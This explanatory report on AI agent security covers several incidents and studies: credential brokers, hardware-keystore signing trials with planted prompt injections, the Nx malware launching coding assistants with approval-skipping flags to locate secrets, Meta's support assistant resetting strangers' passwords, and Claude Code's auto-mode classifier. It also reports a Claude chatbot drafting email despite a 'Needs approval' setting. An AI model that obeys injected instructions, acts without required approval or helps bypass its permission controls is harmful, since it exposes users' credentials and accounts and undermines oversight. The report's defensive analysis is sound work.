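### Tokens while the user is asleep

Some agents work at night on other people's accounts, for instance by collecting tax receipts from a user's email. Auth0's *Token Vault Privileged Worker* describes a service, also in early access, for such agents. The agent identifies itself with its own private key or certificate, and names the user it is acting for and the connection it needs, such as Gmail. Auth0 checks the request and returns a short-lived access token, but keeps the longer-lived token that the user originally granted.

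This is unattended key release, as with a disk that unlocks itself, and Auth0 sets conditions on it. Each agent credential covers at most five connections and 20 scopes (kinds of permitted action). Every request needs a previously unused identifier, and Auth0 refuses the request if it can't check the identifier. The customer can restrict requests to certain network addresses. The agent must also state a business purpose, which Auth0 records.

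These conditions can stop a thief who copies the credential, but an attacker who controls the agent can meet nearly all of them. The agent's software creates the new identifiers, and a language model can easily write a plausible business purpose. The caps on connections and scopes still apply, but they don't limit the number of users. If a credential is valid for the Gmail connection of 10,000 users, an attacker might be able to collect tokens for all of them, one user at a time, although Auth0 describes the damage from a leaked credential as small and bounded.

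The agent also receives the access tokens, so an attacker can copy them. The address restriction covers requests to Auth0, so the attacker may still be able to use a copied token at Gmail from another address until it expires.

| | Infisical Agent Vault | HashiCorp Vault | Auth0 Privileged Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | The service's reply | The secret itself | A short-lived access token |
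| Main limit on a captured agent | The list of services and the rights of each token | The permissions in the current token | Five connections and 20 scopes |
| What an attacker can keep | Nothing, unless a service repeats the key | Any secret the agent read | Tokens, until they expire |
| What a person approves | New services and credentials | The delegation to the agent | Nothing at the time of the request |

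As their makers describe them, none of these designs requires a person to review an individual email, payment or deletion before it happens. A customer who wants that has to add an approval gate elsewhere. Without one, the agent can do whatever the connected services allow, and the best protection is a token with narrow permissions. Later experiments on hijacked models tested that protection.

### Signing keys in hardware

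A stolen signing key is especially damaging because people rely on signatures to tell whether code, contracts and software releases are genuine. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) reports that early in 2026 a malicious email made an agent built on the OpenClaw framework leak private keys in less than five minutes. Sambrook and Sovio, who work at Huawei, propose keeping such keys in a hardware keystore. This device, such as a smart card or a TPM, creates the key internally and returns only signatures, so the key is never on the agent's computer for the agent to leak.

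The agent can still request a signature on the wrong document, just as the trap at Matrix.org could request the wrong login. Sambrook and Sovio measured the two problems separately. They gave three language models signing tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material the models read, using wording from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. They also told the models to follow all instructions, so the results show what the defences do when a model is easy to mislead.

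In 36 trials, the key was in an ordinary file and the planted instructions told the agent to read it out. The attack succeeded 8 times. When the researchers moved the key into the keystore, this attack could not succeed because there was no file to read. But with the key behind the keystore interface and no further checks, instructions to sign a document that the user had not chosen still succeeded in 18 of 108 trials.

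Most of the trials used a software imitation of a TPM, though the researchers also ran their system with a real one. The choice hardly affects this result, because both return a signature to any caller with a valid session.

### A fingerprint of the document

Sambrook and Sovio put several checks in front of the keystore, including limits on which tools the agent can call and how many signatures it can request in a session. For the most important check, a human operator computes a hash of the document, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, and registers it before the agent starts, through a channel the agent can't use. The system then refuses to sign anything with a different hash.

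All 144 attacks failed with the full system on, whereas 18.1% had succeeded before. The margin of error allows for a true success rate of up to 2.6%, but attacks that substitute a document fail by design, because a different document has a different hash however thoroughly the attacker has misled the model. The same check stopped attacks from a compromised tool whose description contained the malicious instructions. The system blocked none of the 10 legitimate tasks that the models attempted while it was on.

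This works only if the document exists before the agent starts. An operator can register the hash of a code change they have reviewed and let the agent submit it, but if they ask the agent to find and fix a bug, there is no change to register yet.

For these cases the system uses a second language model as a judge, and then a person. The judge compares the user's request with the proposed signature. It is given details such as the file's name and size but not the contents, because an attacker could plant instructions there too. When the user asked for a signature on "contract.txt", the judge blocked all 60 attempts to substitute "appendix_b.txt" but approved all 60 in which the attacker's file was named "contract_v2_final_approved.txt".

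The judge did no better when the user's request was vague. When the user asked the agent to go through an inbox and sign whatever needed signing, the judge approved all 264 signature requests, including the malicious ones. The only remaining protection was a rule that a person must confirm any document without a registered hash. That rule reduced the attack's success rate to zero, from 86.7% for one model and 100% for another.

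That zero depends on counting an attack as blocked whenever the system stopped to ask a person. Someone with many documents to sign might well approve a file with "final_approved" in its name. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge the danger of approval fatigue, but their trials do not measure how often people would catch the bad document.

The checks also protect only one path to the key. Git, the program developers use to record code changes, can request signatures directly from a keystore. An agent that can run commands on a computer with that setup can sign anything through Git without passing any of the checks. Sambrook and Sovio therefore insist on separate keys for people and agents, and on keeping the direct connection off any machine the agent can reach.

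### Actions that outlast the capture

Hiding a key from an agent prevents an attacker from stealing it for later use. What the attacker can do with the key while controlling the agent depends on the key's scope and on which uses need approval. Some of those uses have effects that continue after the attacker is removed. A new login key keeps working, a planted memory keeps misdirecting the agent, and other people may trust a signature for years. An owner who will tolerate only a few approval gates should start with actions that add credentials, change permissions or stored instructions, or sign something others will rely on.

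## The Nx malware of August 2025: coding assistants run with approval switched off

Nx is a tool that JavaScript developers use to build large projects. It has about six million installs a week from npm, a public package registry. On 26 August 2025, an intruder used the maintainers' publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx. The malware looked for AI coding assistants on each victim's computer and started any it found in a mode that skips human approval.

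### How the publishing token was stolen

The theft began with a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that anyone can submit on GitHub. On 21 August the Nx team added an automated check of pull request titles. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) estimates that Claude Code generated the code for this check. The check inserted each title into a command, so any commands hidden in a title would run too. Someone pointed out the flaw on X that evening, and the team removed the check from the main branch the next day, but it remained in older branches.

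According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), the team had thought the check could do little harm because it had no access to secrets. But it ran with a GitHub token that could write to the project. On 24 August the attacker submitted a pull request to an old branch, with commands in the title, and used the GitHub token to start another automated job with an altered script. This second job published releases, so it had the npm token, which the script sent to the attacker.

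The Nx project required its owners to approve every code change. The attacker bypassed this review by publishing the poisoned versions directly to npm, which required only the stolen token. Maintainers needed a second factor to log in to their accounts but not to publish. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account of the attack, that a person must now confirm each Nx release with a second factor. npm also no longer accepts access tokens for publishing these packages, so an attacker with a stolen token can't avoid this confirmation by publishing directly.

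### Four hours on npm

The first poisoned version appeared at 6:32 p.m. US Eastern time, and the attacker published eight versions of the main package in about two hours. A user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30, but the team didn't notice until 9:58. npm removed the packages at 10:44, after four hours and twelve minutes. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, counts about 5 hours and 20 minutes, up to when an owner revoked the compromised account's access. Two minor packages stayed available until 6:20 the next morning.

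The malware was a script that ran automatically when a computer installed the package. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. They had an editor add-on called Nx Console, which downloaded the latest release of Nx to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware.

The script did nothing on Windows. On Macs and Linux machines, it collected npm credentials and environment variables, where developers often keep keys. It obtained the user's GitHub token by running an ordinary command in GitHub's command-line tool. It then created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and posted the stolen data there, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. It also added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever the user opens a terminal.

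GitHub disabled the repositories after about eight hours. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public, and over 2,000 distinct secrets that Wiz or others verified. GitGuardian (2025), which searches public code for leaked credentials, found 2,349 secrets, about half of them still valid. Taking down the repositories did not cancel the leaked GitHub tokens, and almost 90% of them still worked a day later. On 28 August an attacker began using the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767.

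### How often the assistants complied

The script checked for three assistants that run in a terminal: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. Each has a start-up option that lets it act without asking the user ("--dangerously-skip-permissions" in Claude Code, "--yolo" in Gemini). The script started each assistant it found with this option and a prompt to search the disk for files likely to contain valuable data, such as cryptocurrency wallets and configuration files, and save a list of their locations.

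Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), published within days of the attack, reported that this had worked "in hundreds of cases". Wiz's later analysis suggests the method was much less effective. About half of all victims had at least one of the assistants, most often Claude Code. Many of these assistants were unusable because the user had run out of credit or had not set them up properly. Claude Code rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini rejected fewer. Overall, the assistants led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases.

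Wiz found over 20,000 of those files in its sample, but they contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. In many cases the assistant had searched only the folder that contained Nx itself, and the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless Nx files.

GitGuardian, using a different sample, found an assistant on 33% of compromised systems. Of the 366 systems where the malware tried to use one, 95 (26%) produced the requested list. GitGuardian suggests that many assistants refused, and calls this a potentially valuable security control. Some did refuse explicitly, but judging by Wiz's figures, refusals probably explain only a minority of the failures. If a quarter of the 366 refused, refusals would account for about 90 of the 271 failures, and the rest would have had more ordinary causes.

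Refusals are also a weak defence because the attacker can reword the request, as this attacker did several times in one evening. One version claimed to be part of an authorized security test. Wiz links that claim to more refusals, and the attacker dropped it in a later version. A request to list configuration files is hard to recognize as malicious anyway, since developers have ordinary reasons to make it.

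### What the malware could do without them

A strong objection to treating this as a case about AI agents is that the malware ran under the user's account and could already read every file that the assistants could. The code that Snyk published supports this objection, because the assistants only had to list where files were, and the script then opened the files and copied their contents itself. The script could also have searched for the files itself, since matching file names against a list of patterns takes a few lines of ordinary code.

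The most damaging thefts were of GitHub and npm tokens, which the script took without using an assistant. The files that the assistants found contained at most about one in twenty of the verified secrets.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attack on one company that began when an employee opened an editor with Nx Console and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. Over the next three days, intruders used the token to find the credentials of an automated account, and used those to enter the company's AWS systems. Their role there could create other roles, so they created one with full administrator rights. They then copied stored files and destroyed production servers and databases. The report's summary credits language models with a large part in this attack, but its detailed account says only that the malware "attempted" to search the computer with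 one, and traces everything afterwards to the stolen token.

So the assistants gave the attacker no new rights, because the malware already had the same access. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, could write to a file that the customer couldn't. An attacker who captures an agent gains nothing from the parts of its unattended authority that they already have.

The assistants did save the attacker some work. A written request can cover many kinds of files without a separate rule for each, and the attacker can change the request without touching the rest of the program. Wiz says the approach may also avoid detection, because security software looking for known malicious code might not react to a trusted program reading files. But the approach is less reliable, as the failures above show.

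Another attacker apparently tried the method in February 2026, publishing two poisoned versions of an editor add-on for Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Van der Zee and Burckhardt report in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX in Aqua Trivy* that the added code ran local assistants in "highly permissive modes". GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) describes a prompt designed to gather sensitive information and publish it through a GitHub repository. The Nx malware had copied and uploaded data with its own code, so the Trivy attacker seems to have left more of the work to the assistant.

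The assistant would be much more useful to the attacker if it had access that the malware lacked. Suppose a company runs its assistant under a separate account that can change production servers, and lets any program on a developer's laptop send it tasks. Malware on the laptop can't reach those servers directly, but it can send the assistant a task that changes them. An approval gate is then the only obstacle, and it is useless if the malware can turn it off.

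### A switch that any program can use

The Nx malware started its own Claude Code session with approval switched off, so a user who carefully approved every command was not necessarily safer than one who skipped approval. The option is meant for the user's convenience, but the operating system generally can't distinguish a command the user typed from one that a program issued under the same account.

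Claude Code was a partial exception because it required users to accept the no-approval mode before it would run. Wiz lists this requirement among the common causes of failure. It presumably protected some people who had never used the mode, but not those who had already accepted it. The protection is fragile if the assistant records acceptance in a file that the user can edit, because malware can edit that file too.

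Even with approval off, Gemini could by default work only within certain folders, which stopped almost a quarter of the attempts to use it. The restriction helped because it did not depend on anyone answering a prompt. But a program that starts an assistant can often choose the folder it starts in, so the next attacker could probably get around a limit based on that folder.

Removing the no-approval option would not fully solve the problem either, because a program that starts the assistant in a terminal can also supply the keystroke that answers the approval prompt. An approval can stop malware on the same account only if it comes from somewhere the malware can't control, such as another device.

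### Settings that only an administrator can change

Companies can now turn off the no-approval mode on employees' computers. GitHub announced this in June 2026 for the command-line version of its Copilot assistant and for the VS Code editor (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*). OpenAI's Codex has a similar rules file for administrators, according to PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*.

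Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains how the lock works in Claude Code. An administrator puts a settings file in a system folder that ordinary programs normally can't change. This file overrides the user's own settings and any options in the command that starts Claude Code. If the file disables the no-approval mode, the option that the Nx malware used has no effect.

Even with the mode disabled, a user can save allow-rules, which let a kind of action run without a prompt. Malware that can edit the user's settings could add a very broad one. Anthropic's example file therefore includes a second setting that makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the administrator's.

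On Windows, a company can store the settings in a part of the system registry that the user can change. Anthropic describes this as an option for administrators who can't write to the protected part, and Claude Code uses it only if it finds no policy elsewhere. A lock stored there may prevent mistakes, but malware running as the user could remove it.

An administrator can also disable a lock by accident. Claude Code accepts settings from several sources, including Anthropic's website and the file on the computer, but by default it takes most settings only from the highest-ranked source that has any. If a company locks the no-approval mode in the file and later uses the website to set something unrelated, Claude Code may stop applying the lock without warning. Administrators can set newer versions to combine the sources, and can check which sources a computer is using.

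Even when set correctly, the lock restricts only the assistant. It would have stopped the Nx malware from running Claude Code with approval switched off, but the script would still have taken the GitHub token. Malware could also steal the key the assistant uses to reach its model and use it in a program that has no approval prompts. The lock is more useful against planted instructions, because then the attacker controls only what the model reads. Anthropic notes that the no-approval mode even skips the prompt for changes to a project's ".claude" folder, where Claude Code keeps settings, so an attacker who captures a session in this mode might be able to weaken the rules for later sessions.

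### Keeping secrets away from the installer

Anthropic advises people to use the no-approval mode only inside an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where the assistant can't cause damage. Claude Code also has its own sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. Administrators can lock the lists of websites Claude Code may contact and folders it may read.

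How much a sandbox would have helped against the Nx malware depends on what was inside it. The script ran during package installation, usually outside any assistant. A sandbox around the assistant alone would have limited the search for files but left the script free to take the tokens. Developers would have been much better protected if they had installed Nx in an environment that contained the project's code but no credentials.

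The table compares these protections when each is the only one in place and the malware doesn't find a flaw in it.

| Protection | Could the script use an assistant without approval? | Could the script take the user's GitHub token? |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves each action in their own sessions | Yes | Yes |
| An administrator disables the no-approval mode | Not with the usual option | Yes |
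| The assistant always runs in a sandbox | Yes, but only within the sandbox | Yes |
| Packages install in an environment with no assistant or credentials | No | No |
| The computer blocks installation scripts | No | No |

Snyk and Google Cloud both recommend blocking installation scripts. This stops malware that runs on installation, but some legitimate packages need these scripts to finish setting up, and a poisoned package can still do harm when the developer runs it. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, offers a check that rejects package versions less than two days old. A two-day wait would have been long enough to avoid the malicious Nx versions, but the check covers only changes to a project's code, so it would not have stopped Nx Console from downloading the latest version automatically.

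Running the assistant in a separate user account offers some of the same protection with tools that operating systems already have. Malware in the developer's account can't normally read the assistant's credentials or edit its settings. A captured assistant can't read the developer's private files either. The separation fails if the developer's account can start the assistant with arbitrary options, because malware in that account can then do the same.

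Coding agents also install packages themselves, which the Nx maintainers listed among the less obvious ways to get infected. If an agent does this inside a sandbox, the installation script is confined there too, but it can still steal any token the agent keeps there for its work. A credential broker on another machine would prevent that theft, though the script could still misuse the token while it runs.

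Companies can require Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, to run its sessions in a full virtual machine. The computer's managed settings file isn't present inside the virtual machine, so an administrator can't assume that a lock set in that file still applies there.

### Attackers who bring their own agent

Attackers also use AI agents of their own, and news coverage easily confuses this with capturing a victim's agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a case from a Google report of September 2026. A criminal group broke into an organization's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to build a team of agents. The group planned, built and carried out a mass credential theft in less than six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026)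 adds that the agents fixed technical problems without a human operator.

No setting on the victim's assistants would have prevented this. The criminals decided what their agents could do without approval, and the agents could use only the access the criminals had already gained or found during the attack. The victim's defences in such a case are the limits on its credentials and any approval its services require. These limits matter more when attackers move quickly. The company in Google Cloud's Nx case detected the intruders after three days, by which time they had full administrator rights. Google Cloud recommends that companies remove the standing permission to create administrator roles and require a second person's approval when someone needs it.

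## Meta's Instagram support assistant: password resets sent to strangers

In the spring of 2026, strangers asked Meta's support assistant for Instagram to reset the passwords of other people's accounts, and the reset messages went to addresses the strangers had supplied. They only had to open a chat, whereas the Nx malware had to be running on a developer's computer before it could start an assistant. Nobody had switched approval off, but only the person requesting each reset approved it. The assistant was a confused deputy, because it could start resets that the people asking had no right to.

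### A faster way back into a locked account

People lose access to Instagram when they forget a password or can no longer open an old mailbox, or when a hacker changes their login details. Recovering a locked account, especially a valuable one, could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a blog quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site. In a *Class Action Complaint* (2024), users allege that Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, does nothing for people who lose accounts to hackers, and they blame layoffs that removed much of its support staff in late 2022 and early 2023. They cite a letter in which state attorneys general reported that complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270% to 740% in a year.

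Meta conceded in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that support "hasn't always met expectations". It announced a test of an AI support assistant, starting on Facebook. It also said it had improved account recovery by getting better at recognizing a person's usual device and location, and by letting people send an optional selfie video as further proof of identity.

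The assistant became widely available in March 2026. Meta (2026) promised the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically respond in under five seconds. It could reset passwords, change privacy settings and report scams. Meta offered these actions on Facebook first, with Instagram to follow, but had also begun offering the assistant to some people in the United States and Canada who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram.

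An assistant that helps people who can't log in needs some other evidence of who they are. Meta said that people would keep a key role in its riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, but it did not mention password resets.

### From 17 April to 31 May

Hackers shared videos of the method on the messaging service Telegram. KrebsOnSecurity, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* and eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account* describe the steps:

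1. The attacker chose an account and used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the owner's home.
2. The attacker requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. In the chat, the attacker gave the account's username and asked the assistant to link a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, and the attacker typed the code into the chat.
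5. The assistant then offered to reset the password.

The code in step 4 proved only that the attacker could read an inbox they had just named. eWeek reports that the news site TechCrunch confirmed the inbox in the video had received the code. In Meta's account, the system emailed a reset link instead of a code. In both versions, the attacker did not need access to the owner's mailbox.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record that the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May. The flaw may be older. 404 Media found that Telegram messages described it as several months old, according to *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026). That would place it before the assistant's wide release in March, though Meta had been testing the assistant since December. 17 April may be only the date of the earliest misuse that Meta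 could find.

Meta told Maine that the breach had affected 20,225 people. In its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta counted 37 users there whose passwords were reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. Meta calls this an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. The national figure is presumably an upper bound too, so this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) is wrong to report it as "at least 20,225". However, the count leaves out accounts where an attacker reset the password but two-factor authentication blocked the login, so strangers could have obtained resets for more accounts than they entered.

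Some of the hijackers wanted attention. Over the last weekend in May, pro-Iranian images and messages appeared on the Obama White House's dormant account and on that of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media also names the cosmetics chain Sephora's account. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta confirmed that the Obama White House account was hacked but disputed that it was done through the support assistant.

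Others wanted to sell very short usernames, which collectors pay well for. The hackers claimed to have taken names that would resell for more than half a million dollars in total. Stealing such a name used to require deceiving the owner, breaking into their email or bribing someone at a phone company. An intruder could also read an account's private messages and see the owner's date of birth and linked accounts. Meta says it doesn't know what, if anything, the intruders looked at.

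### Meta's response

Meta says it disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the problem, removed the faulty code and cancelled every outstanding reset link the code had produced. It also required users of potentially affected accounts to authenticate again.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. The Next Web reports that more users lost access to their accounts on Tuesday, and that people in the Telegram channels said the method still worked. The user reports are weak evidence against Meta's claim, because some owners may only just have noticed an earlier theft and others may have run into the new authentication step. The people in the channels were selling stolen usernames, so they had a reason to keep buyers interested. But no public evidence rules out a few takeovers after Stone's statement.

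According to Maine's record, Meta notified the people affected on 19 June and did not offer them identity theft protection. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have published findings about the incident, so most of what is known about it comes from Meta's own letters and from the hackers. MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026) reports that on 30 June Meta was asking a court to dismiss a separate claim, apparently unconnected with the assistant, by Facebook users over how it treated them after they lost accounts to hackers.

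### A bug or a bad design

Meta told the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a separate piece of code, which should have rejected any request whose email address differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug, the system sent the reset link anyway.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) criticized Meta for giving a chatbot the ability to "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process", and told developers not to build support bots that allow account takeovers in one step. He thought the attack barely counted as prompt injection. That seems right, since the attackers made the kind of request the assistant was built to handle, but for accounts that weren't theirs. They didn't hide instructions in a document or persuade the model to break its rules.

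According to Meta's explanation, the requests succeeded because the system didn't compare two email addresses. An ordinary line of code can make that comparison, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the request is. A more capable model might not have helped much, because a thief and a forgetful owner can type the same words. The agent frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited also lack this kind of check by default.

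On accounts without two-factor authentication, a single missing comparison was enough to lose the account, because nothing after the failed check stopped the takeover. Companies should expect to ship a bug like this occasionally, and Willison's complaint is that account security depended so heavily on there not being one.

So the two explanations are mostly compatible. They conflict over the words "as intended", which are true only if "the tool" means the chat and excludes the address check. That distinction matters little to the owner of a stolen account, because Meta built both as parts of one recovery system.

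They may also lead to different repairs. Meta says it will relaunch the assistant only after changing the recovery process to verify the email address before any reset begins. This would largely meet Willison's objection because, although the assistant could still start a recovery, only someone with access to the owner's mailbox could finish it.

A strict check also turns away an owner who has lost that mailbox. If a hacker has already replaced the address on the account, the reset link goes to the hacker. Meta's letter describes the attackers' addresses as "not previously associated with the account", so Meta may be willing to accept an older address, which would help these victims. But people who have lost every address need a support assistant most, and Meta will be under pressure to make exceptions for them.

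### Why two-factor authentication held

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login as well as the password, usually a code from an app or a text message. Meta says attackers who reset a password could get into the account only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

Some early coverage contradicted Meta. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said the attack bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, and Tangermann wrote that changing the email address allowed the hackers to complete it. Meta's version is more convincing because the hackers who released the video also said, according to KrebsOnSecurity, that the method failed on every account with a second factor. They had no obvious reason to play down their own attack. The confusion probably arose because the code that the assistant emailed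 to the attacker looks like a second factor.

The attacker chose the inbox for the emailed code during the chat, but the owner had already registered the phone or app for the login code, and the attacker apparently couldn't change it by talking to the assistant. An attacker could therefore set a new password for a protected account and still not get in. The owner didn't have to notice the attack or refuse anything. Approvals signed on a separate device, covered in a later section, apply the same idea to individual actions.

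According to KrebsOnSecurity, even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of two-factor authentication Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack. Text message codes are weak because a thief can sometimes get a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. Few thieves would go to that trouble for an ordinary account, but some might for a username worth thousands of dollars.

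Two-factor authentication was optional, so owners who had never set it up had no such protection. An intruder might then have turned it on with their own phone, making the account harder to recover. The protection also depends on what support can change. Meta says the assistant can help set up two-factor authentication. If an assistant could also remove it for anyone who claimed to have lost a phone, attackers would ask for that first.

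### Human help desks make the same mistake

The Next Web argues that a human support agent would have verified the requester's identity before changing the address. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told KrebsOnSecurity that callers also talk human support staff into giving them access to other people's accounts, and that chatbots are just as eager to help.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, says this happened to it in August 2023. In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025, Clorox alleges that an intruder phoned its help desk, which the contractor Cognizant ran, and pretended to be an employee who couldn't log in. According to Clorox, the staff reset the employee's password without checking who was calling, and also reset the second factor. Clorox claims about $380 million in damages, mostly for business it lost while it couldn't fill orders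 normally. Cognizant denies responsibility, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk services and failed to protect its own systems.

If Clorox is right, the caller got further than the Instagram attackers could, because the help desk could replace both the password and the second factor. A second factor doesn't protect an account from someone who can persuade support to replace it. Neither company meant to give a reset to anyone who asked. Clorox says that it had given Cognizant a procedure for verifying callers and that the staff skipped it, while the Instagram system had a check that didn't work.

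The chatbot made the mistake much easier to repeat. At ten minutes a call, 20,225 resets by phone would take about 3,400 hours, and an employee would probably become suspicious and warn the others. The assistant was available at any hour, and the same short message could work on one account after another. A human help desk is slower to exploit, which gives the company more time to notice, but one successful call can still be very expensive.

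### Asking the owner instead of the requester

A coding assistant that asks a developer for permission to run a command is usually asking the right person, because developers are entitled to decide what runs on their own computers. In account recovery, nobody yet knows whether the person in the chat is entitled to change the account, and their consent is no evidence that they are. A prompt asking "Are you sure you want to change this address?" would not have stopped the attackers. In the video, the attacker's opening message already offers to send the code.

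The approval has to come from the account's owner, through something the requester can't choose or easily imitate. The checks in this case compare as follows.

| Check | What it shows | Could the requester pass it without the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| A code sent to an address named in the chat | The requester can read that inbox | Yes |
| A connection from near the owner's home | The connection appears to come from there | Yes, with a VPN |
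| A reset link sent to the address on file | Someone can open the mailbox on file | Only by getting into that mailbox |
| A code sent by text to the owner's registered phone | Someone controls that phone number | Only by taking the phone or its number |
| A help desk worker's judgment of a call | The caller sounded convincing | Often, if the worker checks nothing else |

Adding a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer can check evidence from outside the conversation, for instance by calling the phone number on file or comparing a selfie video with earlier photographs on the account. A reviewer who hears only the requester's story has much the same basis for a decision as the chatbot.

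Some owners have lost access to both their phone and their mailbox, so Meta can't use either to ask for their approval. It could instead delay the change and send a warning to every email address and phone number the account has had. If the real owner still has access to one of them, they can object before the requester gets in. Silence is weaker evidence of consent than approval, since an owner on holiday may miss the message, but a three-day wait would still be far shorter than the weeks that recovery could take before.

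Meta could require the owner's approval without slowing down the whole assistant. Approval matters for requests that change who controls an account, such as a new email address or phone number, or the removal of a second factor. The assistant can handle a scam report in five seconds without approval, because reporting a scam gives a stranger no power over anyone's account.

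## Claude Code: replacing the human approver with a classifier

Unlike Meta's support assistant, Claude Code seeks approval from the right person, the developer, but it may ask hundreds of times a day. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions in the developer's place. Auto mode has since become the default, and Anthropic has published figures on how well people and the classifier each screen actions.

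### The permission modes

Claude Code reads and edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can do almost anything the user's account can. It originally asked the user for approval before nearly every edit and command. Anthropic now calls this Manual mode, and *Choose a permission mode* describes it and five others.

| Mode | What runs without review | What happens to other actions |
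|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Reading, project edits and common file commands | The user decides |
| Plan | Reading | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading and most project edits | The classifier decides, with a few exceptions |
| Don't ask | Reading and actions the user allowed in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | The user decides on a few, such as deleting the home folder |

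Users can also save allow-rules. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests. A rule for every command that begins with "python" covers far more, because a Python program can delete files, read keys or contact a website.

The sandbox is a separate choice, and its limits apply whether a person or the classifier approved a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

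### What a 97% approval rate shows

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Anthropic concludes that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

The 97% is weak evidence of this. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 99% of them. The model that reviews requests for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also approves about 99%, and fatigue can't be the reason. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

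Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval skipped altogether.

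A broad rule allowing Python commands lets the agent do, without asking for approval, anything a Python program can do from the user's account. The user may still feel protected because other actions trigger prompts.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority let Codex run any command starting with "python" outside its sandbox. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with approval switched off.

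Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, blame the products for offering poor choices. They tested five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely inspect or control. In one test, they set the Claude chatbot's email tool to "Needs approval", but it created a draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to approve each draft could not require it. This test did not cover Claude Code, where users can turn auto mode off.

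### How auto mode handles an action

When Claude proposes an action in auto mode, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It checks the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule usually sends it to the user, and a narrow allow-rule usually lets it run. Allow-rules broad enough to run any code, such as the Python one, have no effect until the user leaves auto mode.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
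3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that Claude delegates to other agents.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and can try a safer way.

The second step relies on actions being easy to reverse. Developers normally keep a project in version control, which records earlier versions of its files, so they can review all the agent's edits when it has finished and undo any they don't like. A single review takes much less time than answering fifty prompts along the way, and it lets the developer judge the change as a whole.

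The fact that an action can be reversed isn't always enough reason to skip approval. Restoring a file doesn't undo what happened while the altered version was in use. Reading a file changes nothing, but if the file contains a password, the agent now has it, and only blocking a later action can prevent a leak. Anthropic makes an exception to the second step for "protected paths", such as files that control Claude Code's own permissions or run whenever a terminal opens. The classifier reviews most edits to these files even if an allow-rule covers them.

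Version control also can't restore work the developer never committed. Before running a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and reports the result to the classifier.

### What the classifier is shown

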